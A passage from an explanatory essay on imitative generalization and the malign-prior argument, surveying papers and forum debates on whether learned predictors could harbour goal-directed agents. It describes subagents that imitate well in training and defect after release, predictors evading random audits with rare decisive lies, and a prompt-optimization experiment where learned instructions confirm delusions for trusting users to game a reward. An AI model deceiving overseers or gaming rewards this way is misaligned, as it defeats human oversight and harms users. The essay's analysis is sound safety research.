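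Here *V* is the volume of all the settings, and V_ε(*w*) is the volume of those whose predictions match those of *w* to within a tolerance ε on every possible input. If one setting in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ matches, the last term is 1,000 bits. The limit does not assume i.i.d. data, so it still holds if the photos change from animals outdoors to animals indoors. But the settings must match *w* on every possible input, not just on average over the training inputs, so fewer of them match and the limit is looser.

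It is an open question how similar a neural network's prior is to a prior over programs. Bushnaq expects that a program search with enough time and memory could imitate any network with a modest number of extra bits. The converse, that networks could imitate any program this way, is probably false in general, because a family of polynomials counts as a network under Bushnaq's definition but does not behave like a collection of programs. It may hold for networks that can run arbitrary programs, such as transformers (the architecture behind most language models) when they write out their reasoning, though Bushnaq found this harder to prove than expected. Christiano's argument needs something like the converse, because it assumes that a network's prior gives reasonable weight to programs that are themselves good reasoners.

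Networks also differ from the ideal reasoner because they do a limited amount of arithmetic for each answer, whereas the Solomonoff prior places no limit on running time. A commenter on Wyeth's post, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, observed that time limits would usually exclude even our own universe as a hypothesis. This removes the civilisations that steer predictions from simulated universes. The same commenter thought that a search under such limits might instead find an efficient learning procedure, and the limits do not prevent that procedure from having goals.

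Another participant doubted this, because the shortest program for a predictor almost never contains a general learner that runs it. The reply was that in a moderately complicated world, a description of the world can be longer than a description of a learner. Both points are correct. The inner learner can work out a description of the world from the data instead of containing one, but it makes extra mistakes while it does so. It wins only if its better assumptions save more bits than are needed to specify the learner, as in the billion-word example.

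Training is the other large difference. A search over programs considers every candidate, while gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes to a single network. *Proof idea* treats this as a computationally efficient approximation of Bayesian learning over programs with limited length, running time and memory. A contribution to the discussion in *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* argues, despite the title, that learning by local steps is typically a completely different algorithm from updating a prior on the data. If so, a goal-directed predictor whose parts are useless until all of them are in place might never form, however much weight its short description gives it in the prior. Pretraining on human text makes this less reassuring, because representing plans and goals already helps a network predict what people do.

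### What a limit on total error leaves open

Bushnaq's inequality is an error bound, a guarantee about total loss. Commenters on Wyeth's post disagreed about whether such bounds make goal-directed predictors harmless. One commenter proposed replacing Solomonoff induction with a version that limits every program's length and running time. Its total loss would exceed that of any efficient predictor by at most the length in bits of that predictor's shortest program, which seemed sane to the commenter.

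A sceptic replied that a goal-directed predictor also has a very low total loss, and can choose which predictions incur it. If it made 100 confident errors costing 10 bits each, the total of 1,000 bits would average only 0.001 bits per prediction over a million predictions, which a test of average accuracy would hardly detect.

The bound does limit how often a goal-directed program can mislead people. Suppose such a program leads an honest one by 35 bits and loses 10 bits with each miss. After three misses its lead is 5 bits, and after a fourth the honest program takes over. This protects well against an agent that must deceive people many times, but hardly at all against one that needs a single decisive lie.

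The sceptic pointed out that a predictor could make false predictions about options people are unlikely to choose without losing influence. If it predicts that a vaccine programme would fail, people may cancel the programme and never find out whether the prediction was true. The bound also assumes that the learner updates after every prediction. Once engineers stop training a network and release it, a predictor's mistakes no longer reduce its influence.

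The commenter who proposed the bounded version conceded that the guarantee covers programs that only output predictions, not programs that can trick the hardware they run on. The sceptic offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining how error bounds rule out goal-directed predictors. Nothing in the exchange shows that such predictors are likely to form. The sceptic argues only that a low total loss is no evidence against them.

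### The argument that imitators are safe

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, think the danger is improbable for systems that learn only to imitate people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor and easily detected imitation of any human, so training pushes strongly against it. They conclude that anyone who predicts the opposite needs a very careful argument, and they look for gaps in six such arguments.

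One of the six is Christiano's argument about simulated civilisations. Cohen and Hutter think, contrary to Christiano, that a program that samples directly from "important and exploitable" worlds is simpler than one that simulates beings who do the sampling. They add that such beings would have to be intelligent but not mind that the scheme uses resources, that it might be futile, and that they couldn't check whether it worked. This criticism is fair, and it resembles the obstacles Wyeth raises.

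Another concerns deception by part of the network. In this story, a goal-directed part, or subagent, realises that training changes its weights. It imitates people well so that training leaves it unchanged, then acts on its own goal after release. Cohen and Hutter reply that the subagent needs beliefs that its task does not supply. Its usefulness depends only on the prediction it helps to produce, so it has no need to think of itself as living on a computer on Earth, or to expect its environment to last beyond the next update.

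They also doubt that the subagent could protect itself. Some other part of the network must work out what a person would do, and during training the subagent only approves the result, which takes no intelligence. They therefore expect training to replace the subagent with a constant "yes", or to reuse its weights for something that improves predictions. They compare this to a network that learns to identify the subjects of pictures and the artists of songs, then trains only on pictures and gradually loses its ability with songs.

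Cohen and Hutter say that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the architecture. If the subagent and the imitator share weights, training on imitation may preserve both, although they expect that the unused function would still fade. The argument is also weaker against the reasoner Christiano describes than against an idle subagent, because that reasoner's planning makes the predictions good. Training can remove only its step of deciding whether to cooperate, and the pressure to remove that step may be weak if it takes little computation.

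The beliefs that Cohen and Hutter consider unnecessary could also become useful. Modeling its effects on the world can help a system that runs programs and sees the results during training, unlike one that only continues text. Cohen and Hutter limit their reassurance to imitators and regard agents that learn through reinforcement to plan over long periods as a serious danger. Their argument therefore offers little reassurance about a chatbot that gets substantial training of that kind after pretraining.

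### Are dangerous goals more probable?

The same dispute arises about goals. An unfinished survey, *How likely are malign priors over objectives*, supposes that an advanced AI pursues some objective, and that a prior over objectives, updated on training scores, determines which one. The prior is malign if objectives that make deception and disaster useful have a high total probability. The survey collects six arguments from writers on AI risk that the prior is malign, and finds none conclusive.

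| Argument for a malign prior | Reply in the survey |
|---|---|
| Evolution produced people who do not pursue what evolution "wants" | It is unclear what evolution wants, and other training methods may have other results |
| Dangerous goals may need only a short program | The author knows of no case where program length predicted what a trained system did |
| Dangerous goals are numerous | Simple counting also implies that machine learning cannot generalize, which is false |
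| Systems will naturally extend their goals to larger scales | Researchers' sense of what is natural may predict little about advanced AI |
| Dangerous goals may cause few problems before AI far exceeds human ability | They may well cause problems earlier, and developers would need general solutions then |
| Dangerous goals earn more reward | Engineers routinely accept a worse training score in return for better generalization |

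The reply to the counting argument is strong. A million dangerous goals, each a million times less probable than an honest one, are together only as probable as the honest one, so their number means little without their probabilities. The reply about program length is also fair. Shah and colleagues found that networks prefer simple features, but that is little evidence about goals. The reply about early problems is the least reassuring, because a predictor that defects only when nobody can check it would cause no early problems.

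### Why the human prior has to predict well

Christiano's remedy is to give the learner the right prior from the start, so that no agent inside it has an advantage. He had considered many ways to work with a bad prior and limit the consequences, but in 2020 he preferred this approach.

A short calculation shows when this works. Let P be the learner's prior and Q the predictions of some agent inside it. If the data really come from P, the chance that Q gives them at least 2ᵇ times as much probability as P does is small:

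$$\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[\,Q(x)\ge 2^{b}P(x)\,\big]\ \le\ 2^{-b}$$

This follows because Q's probabilities add up to at most 1. An agent that takes 100 bits to specify has to beat P by about 100 bits to make up for its length, and the chance of this is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Agents would still appear among the hypotheses, but any particular one would almost never win.

The guarantee depends on P being right about the world. A human prior could be benign, in that nobody with bad intentions influenced it, and still predict badly. Suppose that the best text people find plausible does worse than some goal-directed predictor by 0.02 bits per question. Over a million questions, the difference is 20,000 bits. If the goal-directed predictor takes 5,000 bits to specify, it is still 15,000 bits ahead, so a search that allows both will choose it. A system that forbids the goal-directed predictor will keep doing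 worse than systems that allow it. Christiano calls a suboptimal learner inherently unstable because it is always easy to slip towards something more efficient.

He accepts that no network will use the ideal prior exactly, since it has limited computing power and relies on approximations. His standard is that the network should not be able to learn a new prior that predictably outperforms the one it started with. He judges performance by the prior people would endorse on reflection, which nobody can write down. This makes the standard hard to test, though a measurable gap on ordinary questions would show that a proposed prior fails it.

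In imitative generalization, Z has to meet this requirement. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes a hypothetical person who may consult Wikipedia for a few hours before answering each question. A network that copied such a person would exceed what people can do unaided while still using human judgment. But a very good predictor may have learned far more than any encyclopedia contains, and in that case Z has to grow. About a year after his original proposal, Christiano wrote that Z would have to reflect something more like the structure of the unaligned network, meaning the one engineers would get by training directly on D. Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, suggested in 2022 that Z would likely end up being a set of network weights.

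If that happens, the proposal becomes hard to distinguish from microscope AI, researcher Chris Olah's idea that engineers could train a network, use tools to read what it has learned, and let people act on that knowledge. Barnes described imitative generalization as a direct search over the readable representations that such tools produce. There is therefore a tradeoff between competitiveness and readability, because a Z that people can read may perform worse than an agent inside the network, and using weights instead may put that agent inside Z.

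### Learning a safe prior with an unsafe one

Even if the right prior would be safe, developers would have to find it using networks whose own prior may be malign. Barnes's procedure uses networks to score texts and labels, and perhaps to propose new texts. A goal-directed predictor in any of these roles would have a reason to steer the search towards a Z that served its goal, and to make that Z look harmless to anyone who inspected it.

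Part of the reply is that these networks only imitate people on i.i.d. samples, which removes much of the danger of bad generalization. Random checks are also likely to catch sustained sabotage. Suppose people check one answer in 100 and recognise every corrupted answer they check. A predictor that corrupts 500 answers has about a 0.7% chance of escaping notice, while one that corrupts a single answer has a 99% chance. The checks therefore protect the sum over D well, since changing it substantially usually means corrupting many judgments, but they do not solve the problem of rare failures that Kokotajlo raised.

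The plausibility score of a text is a single number, which makes it an easier target. But people can read the winning text and judge it themselves, and this is where readability helps most. If they can assess the text, it matters less how the search found it, just as anyone can check a completed crossword without trusting whoever filled it in. A network also can't attach a reassuring explanation to answers it reached some other way, because people have to derive the answers from Z.

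This protection weakens as Z grows. If Z is a library of 10,000 pages and people read 100 of them at random, they have a 1% chance of seeing the one harmful page. A comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that people could trust such a system if some solution to eliciting latent knowledge worked and the model could act only on the readable knowledge base. Both conditions are demanding, and the first, getting a model to report honestly what it knows, is an unsolved problem.

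Developers could also start with networks too weak to contain a goal-directed reasoner and use them to build a better prior for the next generation, which would give the circle a safe starting point. But a weak network would probably also be a poor guide to which texts explain billions of examples, so the first Z might not be competitive, and a stronger network could then gain by replacing it. Whether the process could prevent this at every stage is unknown, and Barnes calls imitative generalization "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

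Cohen and Hutter's argument makes the circularity less worrying, because most of the networks in the procedure imitate people. If training gradually removes a subagent that only ever approves the right answer, networks with a questionable prior can still copy people's judgments safely. The argument does not cover the search for Z, which could still find a text that exploits human weaknesses even if no agent intends it.

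## How good human priors are

Even if no hidden agent corrupts the search for Z, the search can return a bad text because people find the wrong things plausible. Premise 5 is that a human prior can replace a network's bias, and premise 6 is that it would do better. Both depend on which human judgments developers collect, whose they are, and how large a text people have to judge.

A commenter on *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* gives an example with two past battles, in which 50 soldiers beat 5 and 150 beat 15. Three rules fit:

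- The larger side wins.
- A side with an even number of soldiers beats a side with an odd number.
- A side wins if it is exactly ten times as large as the other.

In the next battle, 50 soldiers face 10. The rule about the larger side predicts that the 50 will win, while the other two rules leave the result to chance. The commenter calls those two rules crazy, and most people would probably agree at once. A military historian who thought longer might prefer a rule similar to the ten-times rule, in which a side needs a large advantage to be sure of winning.

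The immediate prior is what people find plausible at first sight. The reflective prior is what they would stand by after thinking it over, and the assisted prior is what they would stand by after doing so with trustworthy help, such as amplification or debate. Christiano and Barnes ultimately want the assisted prior, but labellers who spend a minute on each question mostly supply the immediate one.

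### Whose prior

People also disagree with each other. Christiano compares the assisted people who read Z to the programming language of a universal prior, and Z to a program in that language. A different group of people would then correspond to a different language, and as with "green" and "grue", we cannot tell from the data alone which language is right.

Developers could ask N people and average their probabilities. The average for any text is at least 1/N of what any one person gave it:

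$$\text{Prior}(Z)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{Prior}_i(Z)\ \ge\ \frac{\text{Prior}_i(Z)}{N}$$

With 1,000 people, a text's score is therefore at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9 points, below what its strongest supporter would give it. If the supporter is right, a modest amount of data will make up the difference. Averaging the logarithms instead would nearly eliminate that person's influence. If 999 people give a theory a probability of one in a million and one person gives it one half, the ordinary average is about one in 2,000, while averaging the logarithms still gives about one in a million.

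The ordinary average of people's priors keeps some weight on a crank's view as well as a lone expert's, and it relies on data to tell them apart. Without data, the average only reflects people's disagreement. For example, people disagree about whether an agent trained to reach a yellow line should prefer a yellow gem or a red line.

### Judging a large set of claims

In the discussion of Barnes's post, one objector also argues more generally that people are very bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements, and that this is the main reason we need science. Z will contain many big claims, and the objector had no idea, even in theory, how to assign a prior to all of them together, because they may interact in complicated ways.

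Psychologists have good evidence that people misjudge the probability of combined claims. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda to participants as outspoken and concerned with social justice. About 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If we searched for texts that people find plausible, we would probably find texts with added details of this kind, which make a text more convincing but less likely to be true.

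Small errors also add up. If Z contains 10,000 independent claims and a labeller gives each a probability of 99%, the log prior is about −101. At 98%, it is about −202. Few people can reliably tell 98% from 99%, yet the 101-point difference is eleven times the 9.2 points by which the human prior favoured the dog rule over the snow rule. So an absolute prior for a long text would mostly reflect how the labeller uses numbers.

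One reply in the discussion was that people only have to judge whether a change makes the text more or less plausible, and can have help. This solves much of the problem, because if two versions of Z differ in one independent claim, the other 9,999 cancel out. Claims that interact are harder to judge. A forecast that house prices will keep rising may be plausible on its own but not beside a chapter predicting high interest rates, so labellers need help finding the relevant chapters. People's comparisons can also be inconsistent. If they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the search may depend on which pairs they saw. The person who replied wasn't sure how serious the problem would be in practice.

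Another reply was that no available prior is better than the assisted one. Assisted people can adopt the network's prior whenever they judge it better than their own, so in theory they should never do worse than the network. This works only if they know when to defer. If they defer too readily, they will accept the text that tells people to copy a large network, but if they never defer, they will lose whatever the network has learned that people don't know.

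### Implausible theories that turned out to be true

Collecting more data changes how well each theory fits, but scientists still need a prior to choose among the many theories that fit equally well. The history of continental drift supports this and also shows the consequences of a poor prior.

Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined. He pointed to similar fossils and rock formations on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the theory, partly because the forces he suggested were far too weak to move a continent. Opinion changed in the 1960s, when magnetic stripes in the ocean floor showed that new crust forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards.

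Suppose a geologist in 1930 held odds of 1,000 to 1 against continental drift and thought the fossils three times as probable if Wegener was right, since sunken land bridges could also explain them. The odds would still be 333 to 1 against. If the magnetic stripes on the sea floor were 1,000 times as probable under drift, the odds would then become 3 to 1 in favour. The low prior delayed the right answer for decades but did not prevent it. It wasn't foolish either, because Wegener's mechanism was wrong. Some geologists, such as Alexander du Toit in South Africa, supported drift long before the majority did, and averaging people's probabilities would protect minority views like theirs.

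The delay would be a problem for imitative generalization because people need answers about D* before the decisive evidence arrives. Labellers in 1930 would probably have chosen a Z with fixed continents, and every answer that depended on that assumption would have been wrong. A network's own bias might not have done any better, since the network would have had the same fossil evidence and would also have lacked the magnetic stripes on the seafloor.

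### Patterns that people cannot see

In other cases people can accept a surprising fact and still be unable to use it. *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2018) describes networks trained on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks could tell a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97 and estimate age with an average error of 3.26 years. Researchers had not previously thought that these photographs revealed either.

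With so many patients, a low prior for "the retina shows a person's sex" would hardly matter. The problem is P(*y*|*x*, Z), the labeller's judgment of one photograph given the text Z. If Z only claims that the retina shows a person's sex, labellers still don't know what to look for, so they answer 50% for every photograph and the claim's score doesn't improve, even if the claim is true.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary photos also contain useful patterns that people don't notice. They took photos from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and picked a random class for each one. They made tiny changes to each photo until a trained network assigned it that class, then relabelled it to match. A photo that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, nearly all the labels would look wrong.

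A new network trained only on these photos got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test photos right, compared with 10% for guessing. It could only have learned this from the tiny changes, so those changes must contain patterns that are correlated with cats in ordinary photos. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features, because someone trying to fool the network can easily alter them.

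People would reject a rule based on these patterns, which isn't obviously a mistake. The patterns improve accuracy on i.i.d. photos, but they also let an attacker change the answer without visibly changing the photo. A human prior would trade some accuracy for some robustness. That may be worthwhile for a vault with a diamond in it, but a company that sorts holiday photos would probably choose accuracy.

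### The competitiveness problem

To compete with a network trained directly on D, Z must contain nearly everything useful the network would have learned, and Barnes doubts that text alone can do this. Seeing examples of a dog breed usually teaches a person more than reading about it, because much of the skill is unconscious pattern recognition. She compares the problem to asking a blind person to label photos. They would need written instructions for working through each photo pixel by pixel, with calculations for finding edges and shapes. An annotated network would be much easier for them to use, since they could run it and reason from the results without understanding every step. People are already good at vision, but Barnes finds it much less clear how to help a person follow instructions about how proteins fold.

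Christiano also moved away from text when he came to think that Z must resemble the unaligned network. He had first imagined a Z much larger than any network, which a second network would produce piece by piece as people asked for it. He later expected Z to be about the same size as the network's weights, because the weights are already a condensed version of D and Z only has to compete with them. He thought this might only reframe the original problem.

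Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 billion bytes, or about 4.7 million pages at 3,000 characters a page. Somebody who read a page every two minutes for eight hours a day would need more than 50 years to read them. Christiano assumes for now that people have plenty of time to study Z, because he expects a method that works for them to be straightforward to extend to people with less time.

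In their report on eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues consider letting people adopt the best available description of the world and reason within it. This would save people the time needed to work out their own explanation for everything a network can predict. But the best description may not contain the things people care about, a problem Christiano and colleagues call ontology mismatch.

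Suppose an eighteenth-century chemist believes that burning releases a substance called phlogiston and wants to know how much of it is left in a charred log. A modern chemistry book would improve all the chemist's predictions about ash and smoke, but its theory doesn't include phlogiston, so the chemist would have to decide what the question should now mean. Similarly, a person might use the best description to predict every camera image from the vault and still not know which states in that description count as "the diamond is there". Developers could train a translator on ordinary cases, but it might learn to give believable answers instead of true ones.

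This is a worst case, and some evidence points the other way. Barnes reports that an OpenAI team learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart by studying pictures of what the parts of image networks respond to. For dogs, at least, a good network seems to have many concepts that people recognise. We don't know whether this would hold for proteins or economies, the subjects for which people would most need Z.

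### Experiments that teach networks people's expectations

Researchers have not tested the whole procedure, but several experiments have tried to give a network part of a human prior. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) began by measuring the prior in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*. Participants saw a four-by-four grid of red and white tiles with one tile hidden, and guessed its colour, assuming that a very simple rule had produced the board. The next participant saw the resulting board with a different tile hidden. Over many rounds, boards that fit people's expectations came up more often, and Kumar and colleagues kept the 500 most frequent. These boards reflect an immediate prior, pooled across participants.

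For comparison, they trained a small network to guess hidden tiles on these boards and let it generate boards by the same process. People and artificial agents then had to uncover all the red tiles on a board while uncovering as few white ones as possible. People did better on the people's boards. An agent trained only on the people's boards did better on the machine's boards, which it had never seen. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

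They then trained agents to also predict a numerical summary of people's written descriptions of the boards. These agents beat the original agent on people's boards and did worse on the machine's boards (p = 0.021). When the descriptions only listed the positions of the red tiles, the agent improved on both sets and still did better on the machine's. The useful part of the descriptions was apparently people's own concepts, such as lines, shapes and letters.

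This result supports premise 5 on a very small scale and qualifies premise 6. A human prior helped with boards that people would expect and hurt with the others, as the no-free-lunch theorem would lead one to predict. So premise 6 depends on whether the new cases are more like people's boards or the machine's.

### When the imitation of a prior is shallow

A network can match people on familiar cases and still extend a concept differently. In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) started from Rational Rules, a Bayesian model of human concept learning that favours short logical definitions. They drew 10,000 concepts from it and used meta-learning, which adjusts a network's starting weights until it can learn a new concept from a few examples.

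In one older experiment, people learned from nine labelled objects, each with four yes-or-no features, and then classified all 16 possible objects. The network's answers explained 95% of the variation in people's answers. A network without the special starting weights gave every object the same probability and explained none of the variation.

In another experiment, the figure was only 56%. Participants learned from eight labelled objects, all of which fit the rule that an object belongs to category A if its last two features match. The network classified those eight almost exactly as people did, but disagreed with people on new objects. The table gives the probability of answering "A" for the eight new objects.

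| New object | Last two features match? | People | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | Yes | 66% | 14% |
| 0011 | Yes | 64% | 32% |
| 0100 | Yes | 64% | 30% |
| 1011 | Yes | 66% | 38% |
| 1110 | No | 36% | 66% |
| 1101 | No | 36% | 79% |
| 0110 | No | 27% | 53% |
| 1001 | No | 30% | 63% |

On all eight new objects, people leaned the way the matching rule implies and the network leaned the other way. Rational Rules leaned the same way as people each time, so the network lost this part of the prior when it learned from that model's concepts. A developer who checked only the familiar objects would have thought the network a nearly perfect copy.

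A recent dispute concerns the same method. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) used this meta-learning method to teach a network to prefer simple formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB". On 56 languages not used in the meta-learning, the network needed nearly as few examples as a Bayesian learner, while a standard network needed about ten times as many. The Bayesian learner took between a minute and seven days to learn one language, and the network took at most 2.5 minutes.

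Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) object in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* that this gives the network a good starting point, not a prior. A prior would be a term in the training objective, as log Prior(Z) is in Christiano's, and would keep penalizing implausible rules however long training continued. McCoy and Griffiths stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through small sets of examples. When Well and colleagues trained the network for longer, it fitted its examples better but new strings worse, most clearly in languages where few test strings had appeared in training.

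They also tested whether the network had learned the rule for strings in which some number of As is followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, none with more than 16 As, it scored perfectly on the usual test, which covers only the 25 most frequent strings. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 As, down from 51 after ten examples, while the Bayesian learner had learned the rule for any number. The meta-learning was still useful, since the network generalized from 16 As to 38, but a developer who wanted a human prior to decide unfamiliar cases would want it to survive further training.

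### Editing what a network learns

Another approach lets people remove rules they reject. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, look for directions in a language model's internal activity that correspond to concepts. People can interpret a direction by reading the texts on which it is most active, and decide whether the concept should matter for the task. During fine-tuning, the method deletes the unwanted directions from the model's internal activity. If *h* is the list of numbers that represents the activity and *v* is an unwanted direction of length 1, the model continues with

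$$h' = h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), *h*′ is (0, 4). The component of *h*′ along *v* is always zero, so training does not favor a rule based on it.

Casademunt and colleagues tried this on three tasks, including the insecure-code training that produces emergent misalignment. The method cut misaligned answers about tenfold without hurting performance on the training task, changing the training data, or using examples of the situations in which the model would misbehave. This is some of the best evidence for premise 5, since human judgments of relevance changed how a model generalized. But the method needs a direction that people can interpret, and it removes only concepts that somebody has noticed and rejected.

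*Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) reports the experiment closest to imitative generalization. Biddulph and Carroll improve a model's instructions without changing its weights. One language model attempts many examples of a task under the current instructions, and another sees the attempts with their rewards and writes better instructions. Whatever this process learns should then be readable in the instructions. A commenter on the paper noted big similarities to imitative generalization and did not know of any empirical work on it.

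Biddulph and Carroll used three tasks with rewards that a model could exploit. In one, simulated users asked about delusional ideas, and the reward favoured agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice uncritically in the past. The optimized instructions explicitly told the model to check the user's history, debunk the idea for sceptical users and confirm it for trusting ones. Models trained on the same reward by reinforcement learning only sometimes expressed doubt about the user's claims in their written reasoning, and very rarely mentioned sorting users by trust.

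When a language model then removed the objectionable instructions, cheating generally fell and performance on the real aim rose. Biddulph and Carroll think a person could do this instead, since each run produces only one set of instructions. The person would be applying a human prior at the end of the search, whereas Christiano's objective would apply it throughout.

The results also show the competitiveness problem on a small scale. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, though showing the optimizer examples from a model trained with reinforcement learning narrowed the gap. Some of the gap may come from knowledge that is hard to put into words.

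The effects of readable instructions aren't always obvious. In the task about delusions, the advice to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" looked like a point of style, but leaving it in still led the model to support users' false beliefs. In an early version of another task, the model often failed to criticise its own answers as it was supposed to, even before optimization, so the optimized instructions didn't have to mention this failure. A reader who approved those instructions would have approved only part of what determined the model's behaviour.
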